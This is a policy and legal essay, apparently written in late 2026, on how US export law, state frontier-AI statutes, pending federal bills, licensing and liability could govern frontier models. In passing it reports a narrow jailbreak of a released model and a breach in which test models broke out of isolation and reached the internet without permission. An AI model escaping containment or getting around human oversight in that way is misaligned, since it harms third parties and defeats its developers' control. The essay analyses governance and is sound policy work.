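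Neither model needs an export licence now, but the department has not given up the power it claimed. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

### How someone in the United States can receive an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Emailing a controlled design to a colleague abroad counts as an export.

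Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Someone who shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague at the next desk may therefore have exported it. The rule generally does not apply to permanent residents.

BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for certain exports without writing a new regulation. It does this by sending the company a private "is informed" letter, and the requirement takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment period. In August 2022, for example, BIS used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's exports of certain chips to China and Russia, according to the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

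Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is Section 4817 of the 2018 act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

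The second ground does not seem to support a ban on Canadians. The government could answer that a Russian officer can easily open an account that looks Canadian, but that is a better argument for checking users' identities than for excluding every foreigner. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes "is informed" letters as routine but the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

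### Weights, outputs and remote access

The government could have been trying to control the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, or any foreign use of it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national-security division, considers each possibility in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights. If Anthropic sent a copy of Fable 5's weights to a laboratory in Shanghai, few lawyers would deny that it had exported technology. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its servers and never sends them to customers. A control on weights alone would therefore mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards.

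For an open model, BIS would have to act before the developer published the weights, because the regulations generally exempt published software. The agency might then face a First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that restricted the publication of encryption software. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the government would have a stronger case for restricting weights than it had for encryption software, because weights are computer instructions that people can't read.

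A control on outputs would match the danger more closely. Export rules already cover some information for making cyberattack tools and dangerous pathogens. If a model gives that information to a foreign user, the answer could be an export, much like the engineer's email. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such outputs, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. An order limited to dangerous outputs could also have left Fable 5 online, if its filters worked well enough.

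The order depended on treating remote access as an export, which is the part of it that fits export-control law least well. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

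The Commerce Department could argue that access lets a foreign rival copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. This is a good answer for foreigners living in the United States but a less complete one for users abroad, since sending them object code can still be an export. A chatbot user, however, doesn't receive object code.

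BIS was more cautious when it wrote a general rule on remote access in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in foreign data centres that rent out significant computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. This lets BIS control the chips without claiming that logging in to a computer is an export, but no comparable item crosses the border when someone in Toronto types a question into Fable 5.

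The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put some model weights on the control list but which BIS never enforced. The Commerce Department thus removed the published rule that best fit frontier models, five months after restricting two of them by private letter.

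### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the government's case most forcefully. He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The government also had some reason for caution because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. A serious enough flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could have given the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners.

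Anthropic argued that the hole was much smaller. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the jailbreak as narrow and said that no tester had found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of cyberattack abilities. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. In later tests, Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could demonstrate the same exploit. If those tests were sound, foreign attackers could get whatever the order denied them from other models.

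The government has not published any tests of its own. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

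On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this jailbreak. Its argument would be much weaker if someone found a universal jailbreak, which the company considers likely to happen eventually. Officials would then need to act within hours, and few American laws other than export controls would let them.

### A fast order with no published standard

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the letter arrived. Under consumer-protection law, the FTC would have had to persuade a judge to get even a temporary restraining order. Anthropic also had good reason not to test a doubtful legal theory by leaving the models on, because a wilful violation of export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

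Because the government acted so quickly, nobody outside it knew what standard Anthropic had failed or how the company could meet it. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which are reproduced in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what evidence he had, whether his department had tested other models in the same way, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem before the restriction was imposed, and what would persuade the department to lift it.

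They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they read Section 4817 as requiring. Kessler told the committee that BIS doesn't necessarily put "is informed" letters through the interagency review that licence applications receive. That may answer the question for the military-intelligence ground, but it does not settle what Section 4817 requires.

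One reasonable argument for keeping some standards flexible is that companies can design products around published limits. After BIS published limits on AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia redesigned two chips to fall just outside them and sold the new versions to China until BIS tightened the rule a year later. A developer could likewise train a model to pass a published test. But if the test measures the dangerous ability well, a developer that trains its model to pass is doing what the government wants. Officials could also keep the test questions secret while publishing the level of risk they will accept.

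A company challenging such an order has fewer arguments than usual because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. The company has to argue instead that the department exceeded its powers, as Legion argued, or violated the Constitution.

A constitutional challenge can succeed even when the government invokes national security. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin struck down a separate Pentagon decision labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights and wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle it to retaliate. Anthropic might have made a similar claim about the export order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly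 had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. The Commerce Department would have answered that it was responding to a reported weakness in a particular model.

Anthropic wants Congress to pass a statute that lets the government block a dangerous release through a transparent process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set the standards.

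### What a ban on foreign users leaves out

Export law regulates who receives a technology, so it addresses frontier risk only when the risk comes from foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied by cutting off foreign users and leaving Fable 5 unchanged for Americans. An American criminal could then have kept using the jailbreak. The order did not require a better safeguard, but Anthropic added one while negotiating to get the restriction lifted.

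Export controls are even less suited to loss of control. The danger in the Hugging Face breach had nothing to do with any user's citizenship. BIS could have used a licence requirement as leverage to make OpenAI improve its test environment, but export law sets no standard for how a developer must isolate a model.

Export controls have an unusual advantage for regulating models in internal deployment, because a deemed export doesn't require a sale. BIS could try to bar a developer's foreign researchers from accessing the weights of an unreleased model, which might severely slow a company that depends on them. But a developer with enough American staff could continue its work, and the model itself would pose the same risk.

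Export controls can also work against safety if they drive foreign researchers away or make companies afraid to share information about weaknesses. Amazon's report came from the kind of outside testing that safety researchers encourage. A developer that has seen what followed may hesitate to let another company look for jailbreaks, or may try to restrict whom the tester can tell.

### How well did the 2024 memorandum predict this?

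The Institute for Law & AI ranked existing federal powers by how useful they were likely to be for overseeing frontier AI. It defined oversight as tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier models. The Defense Production Act came first and export controls second, followed by emergency powers, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer-protection powers.

The institute said new uses of export controls for AI oversight were likely soon. It also described "is informed" letters, the tool Lutnick later used, as a way for BIS to act immediately. It was less accurate about what the legal dispute would be. It expected the main objection to be that stopping a developer from releasing a dangerous model, such as one that could help make biological weapons, violated free speech. In the 2026 case, the danger was cyberattacks, and lawyers mostly argued about whether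 using a model remotely counts as an export. Legion raised a related point about information, but its case ended before a judge considered it.

The Defense Production Act has mattered less than its first-place ranking suggested, because President Trump revoked the Biden order that relied on it. The FTC's lower ranking looks about right. The institute thought the agency was unlikely to license models but somewhat likely to help track their creation, and the document demands of October 2026 give it information but no power to approve a release.

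The institute also concluded that existing powers could not together form a complete oversight regime. The June order supports that view, because it stopped the spread of two models for a few weeks but did not limit how Anthropic or anyone else could train later models.

### Requests to developers

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on June 26, the day Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. Most people could use neither model, but Anthropic was under a legal order backed by penalties, while OpenAI was complying with a request. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for future models.

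A request of this kind needs no legal authority because the company may refuse. But by the administration's account, officials had also asked Anthropic to pause its release, Anthropic declined, and the licence requirement followed. OpenAI agreed to limit its own launch two weeks after seeing this happen.

In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate with the supposedly voluntary testing framework. Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the framework, and that companies were now aware of this. In Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, had already described the framework as mandatory in practice. He thinks frontier models do need regulation, but that improvising it company by company could deter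 the investment that American AI depends on.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not use their regulatory power to coerce it into suppressing someone else's speech. A developer could try to apply this ruling to a delayed release, but it would have to convince a court that releasing a model is protected speech and that the official's request was really a threat. Kessler's remark would help show that the request was a threat, but a developer that has publicly endorsed the delay would have trouble claiming that officials forced it.

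Officials can also get more by negotiating than they have the power to order. Before the government restored Fable 5, Anthropic promised to give it early access to models that advance national-security capabilities, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. CyberScoop reports that Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no statute requires the department's approval for a release. If Anthropic broke these promises, the Commerce Department would have no obvious way to enforce them directly. The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

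## Laws and bills written for frontier models

California enacted a frontier AI safety law in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first in the United States. American states have a general power to protect public health and safety, so legislators could regulate catastrophic risk directly, without having to treat a dangerous model as a misleading advertisement, a defective product or an export.

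The law, SB 53, is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to have reasonable safeguards and outside audits before releasing a model. It would also have banned models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Newsom objected, among other things, that the bill singled out the largest models when small specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators then shifted towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy. SB 53 still singles out the largest models, but it requires much less of their developers.

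### What the three state laws require

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. All these developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

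- publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its weights and decides whether to deploy a model
- explain in the framework how it manages risks from internal deployment, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight
- follow the framework, and review it at least once a year
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment
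- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

ZwillGen (2025) lists the reports to the state among the law's highlights. They are unusual because they cover models that nobody outside the company can use. Developers normally send them to the Office of Emergency Services every three months but can set another reasonable schedule. However, the office has no power to test the models, and it learns nothing about risks the developer never assessed.

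Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but the law gives victims of a dangerous model no right to sue. The Unfair Competition Law might still allow a private suit. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private group use that law to sue over cigarette sales to minors, even though the criminal statute behind the claim gave it no right to sue. SB 53 reserves penalties for the attorney general but doesn't mention injunctions, so a nonprofit that had lost money could ask a judge to order a developer to follow its own framework. The developer would argue that legislators meant only the state to enforce SB 53, and a judge could well agree.

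New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act does not. Morrison Foerster finds that the frameworks and transparency reports it requires are identical to California's.

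The main difference is who supervises. New York is creating an office that can write rules inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Davis Polk notes that the state's attorney general can also enforce some of the duties. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement that gives its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, names its owners. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that the developer also pays a share of the department's costs. These steps register the company but don't involve a review of the model. The power to write rules could matter more, because the office can add detail without waiting for the legislature.

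Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as very similar to the other two laws except for its audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the whistleblower and state-disclosure duties begin in January 2027, while the framework and audit requirements begin in January 2028.

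The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers will deploy the same models in these states as everywhere else. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that sought to take control of AI regulation from the states, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

### How a developer's own promises become binding

Without a law like SB 53, a safety framework is a voluntary promise, and the FTC would have to prove that breaking it deceived customers. SB 53 makes breaking the framework a violation in itself.

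Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that gives beginners real help with pathogens until a filter blocks 99% of a set of test requests. The developer then releases the model when the filter blocks only 90%. California's attorney general can prove the case with the framework and the test results, without showing that anyone relied on the promise or fell ill.

But if the developer had promised 85% in its framework, the same release would have been lawful. If it had promised "appropriate safeguards", the attorney general would have to argue about what was appropriate. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore lower the figure to 90% and release the model the next day, before publishing the change or the justification.

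The main objection to all three state laws is that they don't require a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that no existing law requires this, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. On September 16, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked the Senate to have the government set binding standards instead.

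The Illinois audits don't answer this objection, because the auditor checks whether a company follows its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An auditor would catch a developer that promised a filter and never installed it, so a developer that expects the audit may prefer not to promise a particular filter.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Published frameworks also let legislators compare companies' methods before making any of them compulsory. This argument has been weaker since the summer of 2026, because some precautions now look clear enough to require. One is stopping a test when an agent reaches the internet without permission, a rule that would not go out of date with the next model.

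### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four co-sponsors. The bill grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte formally joining her.

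The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies by size as well as by training computation. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish and follow a framework, as in California, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce sets minimum requirements for the framework's contents. A "very large" developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

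The bill defines good enough. Precautions are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This would remove a difficulty that the FTC has with unlikely disasters, because a small chance of a huge loss counts in the calculation. However, it also sets a low bar. The model with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing an outbreak has an expected cost of $2.6 billion a year, so it would pass easily if its benefits were worth $20 billion a year. It would pass even if a safeguard costing $400 million a year could remove the whole danger, because the test compares total benefits with total risk and ignores what one more safeguard would achieve. American negligence law has a better test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a company is careless if it omits a precaution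 when

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Here $400 million is far less than $2.6 billion, so leaving out the safeguard would be negligent. A draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September could have led to this stricter result. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, which in ordinary negligence law means a duty to take reasonable precautions. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws.

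Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and hires its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a strong incentive to report problems, but it only works if enough competent verifiers exist. ARI says no independent market for this work exists yet and wants the government to do the work first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal, also suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories.

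Another weakness of the bill is that the Under Secretary may raise its thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given ability, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the computation threshold, and the Under Secretary could not extend the bill to cover it.

The most powerful tool, in Section 8, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last up to 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in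 Washington.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this means the risk has to exist now, but the disaster can be years away and quite improbable. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant the word "imminent" to add something, and a judge reluctant to shut down a valuable model might agree.

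Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have expected a statement of reasons and the conditions for restoring Fable 5, but the Commerce Department's export-control letter included neither. Officials could still have used export law by citing concerns about foreign military users rather than a catastrophe.

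The July bill's treatment of state law drew most of the criticism. The bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's summary listed the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the clause's targets. The Foundation for American Innovation considered the bill unusually promising and noted that states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected to the preemption and to the lack of a whistleblower channel. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the earlier discussion draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

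Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. They also report that it sets no binding federal safety standards, so the objection to the state laws still applies to it.

### Approval before release and evaluators inside companies

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the assessments. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The bill would at least give the review a legal basis, whereas OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after only a request from officials.

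However, a duty that depends on release has the familiar gap of not covering models that companies don't plan to release. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release, so OpenAI would have had no reason to apply for approval. Schiff wants supervision to start earlier, though. In September, he described independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

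The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models against government standards before both internal and external deployment, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft comes closest to the minimum standard that ARI found missing from every earlier proposal. But a test before internal deployment would not have prevented the July breach, because the models broke out during a test. To prevent a similar breach, the standards would also have to cover how developers isolate models during testing.

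The SAFE draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation powers that the other bills don't include. The Center could make developers set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers would also help with the antitrust problem. Rival developers that agree to slow down may be restricting output illegally, but following a government order isn't an agreement between rivals.

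| Law or bill | Outside check | Review before release | Power to stop a model | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None required | No | No | In force |
| RAISE Act | None required | No | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois act | Yearly audit against the developer's own framework | No | No | Starts in January 2027, audits in January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | No approval needed | Yes | July version in a House committee, since revised |
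| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Approval required | Yes | Introduced in the Senate the day before |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Tests against government standards | Yes | Discussion draft |

None of these federal proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills it hasn't passed by then. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would apply 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after passage.

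### Should regulators use existing law first?

In April 2023 the FTC and three other federal agencies issued a joint statement that their existing powers apply to automated systems. The practical case for relying on those powers is that officials can use them now. While Congress was still discussing drafts, Florida sued OpenAI, eight more states followed, and the FTC demanded documents. Judges can also apply an old rule to new facts without first defining a frontier model.

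The strongest reply is that the FTC has little power over a developer that accurately describes alarming test results and then releases the model anyway. Agencies that stretch an old statute to reach such a developer may also end up with less power than before. The FTC used Section 13(b) to win refunds for decades, until *AMG Capital* ended that practice and left it with Section 19, which has stricter conditions.

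Regulators should start with existing law when companies mislead people or have already caused harm. The availability of existing law is not a good reason for Congress to delay new legislation, since none of the pending bills would stop the FTC or the states from bringing those cases in the meantime.

### Licensing and its critics

*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* (2023) is an early and influential statement of the case for licensing. Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of whom worked for AI developers, argue that frontier models are hard to regulate for three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and a model can spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation.

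Their proposal has three stages. Governments and outside experts would first develop safety standards, such as risk assessments before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Developers would then register and report, so that regulators could anticipate new developments. Finally, a regulator would enforce the standards with penalties or, in a stronger version, by licensing the deployment or even the training of frontier models. The co-authors acknowledged that licensing could slow innovation and favour incumbents.

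OpenAI was calling for licences at the time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the debate then moved from licensing to publishing safety frameworks, as the US government came to see regulation mainly as a threat to innovation. The MONITOR Act shows that licensing has returned to the debate.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so a licensing system that begins with a handful of companies would eventually have to police thousands. They also argue that licensing would concentrate the technology in a few firms, and that a flaw in one firm's model would affect everyone who relied on it.

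Licensing can't keep an ability scarce forever, but a delay of a year or two is valuable if defenders use it, for instance to repair software that a new model can break into or to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Licensing would be most useful against new abilities, which only the richest developers can produce, and least useful against old ones that have become cheap.

The government's capacity to evaluate models is a more immediate problem. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement for government evaluation is only as effective as the evaluators' staff and tools allow. An overloaded evaluator could keep a safe model off the market for months, or approve a dangerous one without examining it closely. Congress could reduce these delays by setting deadlines, but a model approved because its deadline had passed could still be dangerous.

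### Should the law follow the company or the model?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating large developers as organisations. A company's duties would begin when it spends a great deal on AI research and development, whatever the size of any one model.

One reason to regulate the developer rather than each model is that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers also improve models by letting them reason for longer when they answer. A more important reason is that many frontier risks come from how a company works. Weak security could expose valuable research as well as model weights, and a developer can run an unreleased model carelessly inside its own network. A regulator that supervises the company can examine these practices without waiting for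 a particular model to count as finished. Banking regulators similarly examine a bank's controls as well as its loans.

The Hugging Face breach supports them because lawyers can dispute whether the prototype was a separate model under the AI Act, but nobody doubts which company ran the test. The July FRONTIER Act adopts part of the idea through its spending thresholds, but none of the Act's duties apply until a company trains a large model.

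Spending is an imperfect measure too. A company that spends $300 million a year would reach only $900 million in three years and stay out of the bill's "large" tier, yet it might build a dangerous model by adapting one whose weights another developer had published. The revenue tests also exclude companies that spend heavily but sell little. Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could spend $20 billion on a frontier model and remain outside the "large" tier, because the bill requires both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue. SB 53's framework duties have the same gap, because they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

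A legislature could fix this by letting either spending or a model's measured abilities trigger the duties. The regulator would continuously supervise companies with large budgets, and a smaller developer would come under the law if tests showed its model had a listed dangerous ability. The regulator would still have to find that developer, which might not know its model needed testing.

### Strict liability after harm

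*AI Governance Under Political Constraints* argues for relying on strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if the developer took reasonable care. Strict liability requires less of politicians than licensing does because they don't have to set up a testing agency or agree on how safe a model must be. Developers, who know their models best, decide which precautions are worth paying for.

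The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could then probably recover its losses without showing that anyone at OpenAI had intended the break-in or been careless. The rule suits loss of control better than deliberate misuse. If a model helps a terrorist with a pathogen, the developer will argue that the terrorist, not the model, took the harmful action.

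Critics answer that a developer can't pay for a disaster larger than everything it owns. Gabriel Weil, who also wants to extend liability for rogue agents, took up this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers pay for the catastrophes they risked. Suppose that each minor breach had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a $2.6 trillion disaster, of which the developer could pay only $300 billion:

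punitive damages = 0.001 × ($2.6 trillion − $0.3 trillion) = $2.3 billion

The developer would then pay for the danger before the disaster happened, while it could still afford to. The proposal is ingenious, but a jury would have to estimate a probability that experts can't agree on. The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the victim of the breach had lost $5 million, the punitive damages under Weil's proposal would be 460 times the compensation.

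Compulsory insurance is more promising. An insurer that might have to pay would inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more for bad ones. Congress has used this approach for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to carry private insurance and share the cost of a large accident. The insurance and shared contributions now total about $16 billion, far less than the outbreak in the example would cost. Congress also requires nuclear operators to have a licence, and has never relied on liability alone to keep reactors safe.

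If Congress combines licensing with liability, it will have to decide whether approval protects a developer from lawsuits. The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on medical products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked a patient's claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician who had lost her arm sue a drug company over a warning label the FDA had approved. Developers will want approval to protect them, since they would have done everything the regulator asked. ARI wants Congress to state that compliance gives no immunity. That seems wiser while the evaluators are new and understaffed, because the threat of lawsuits would give developers a reason to fix dangers the evaluators missed.
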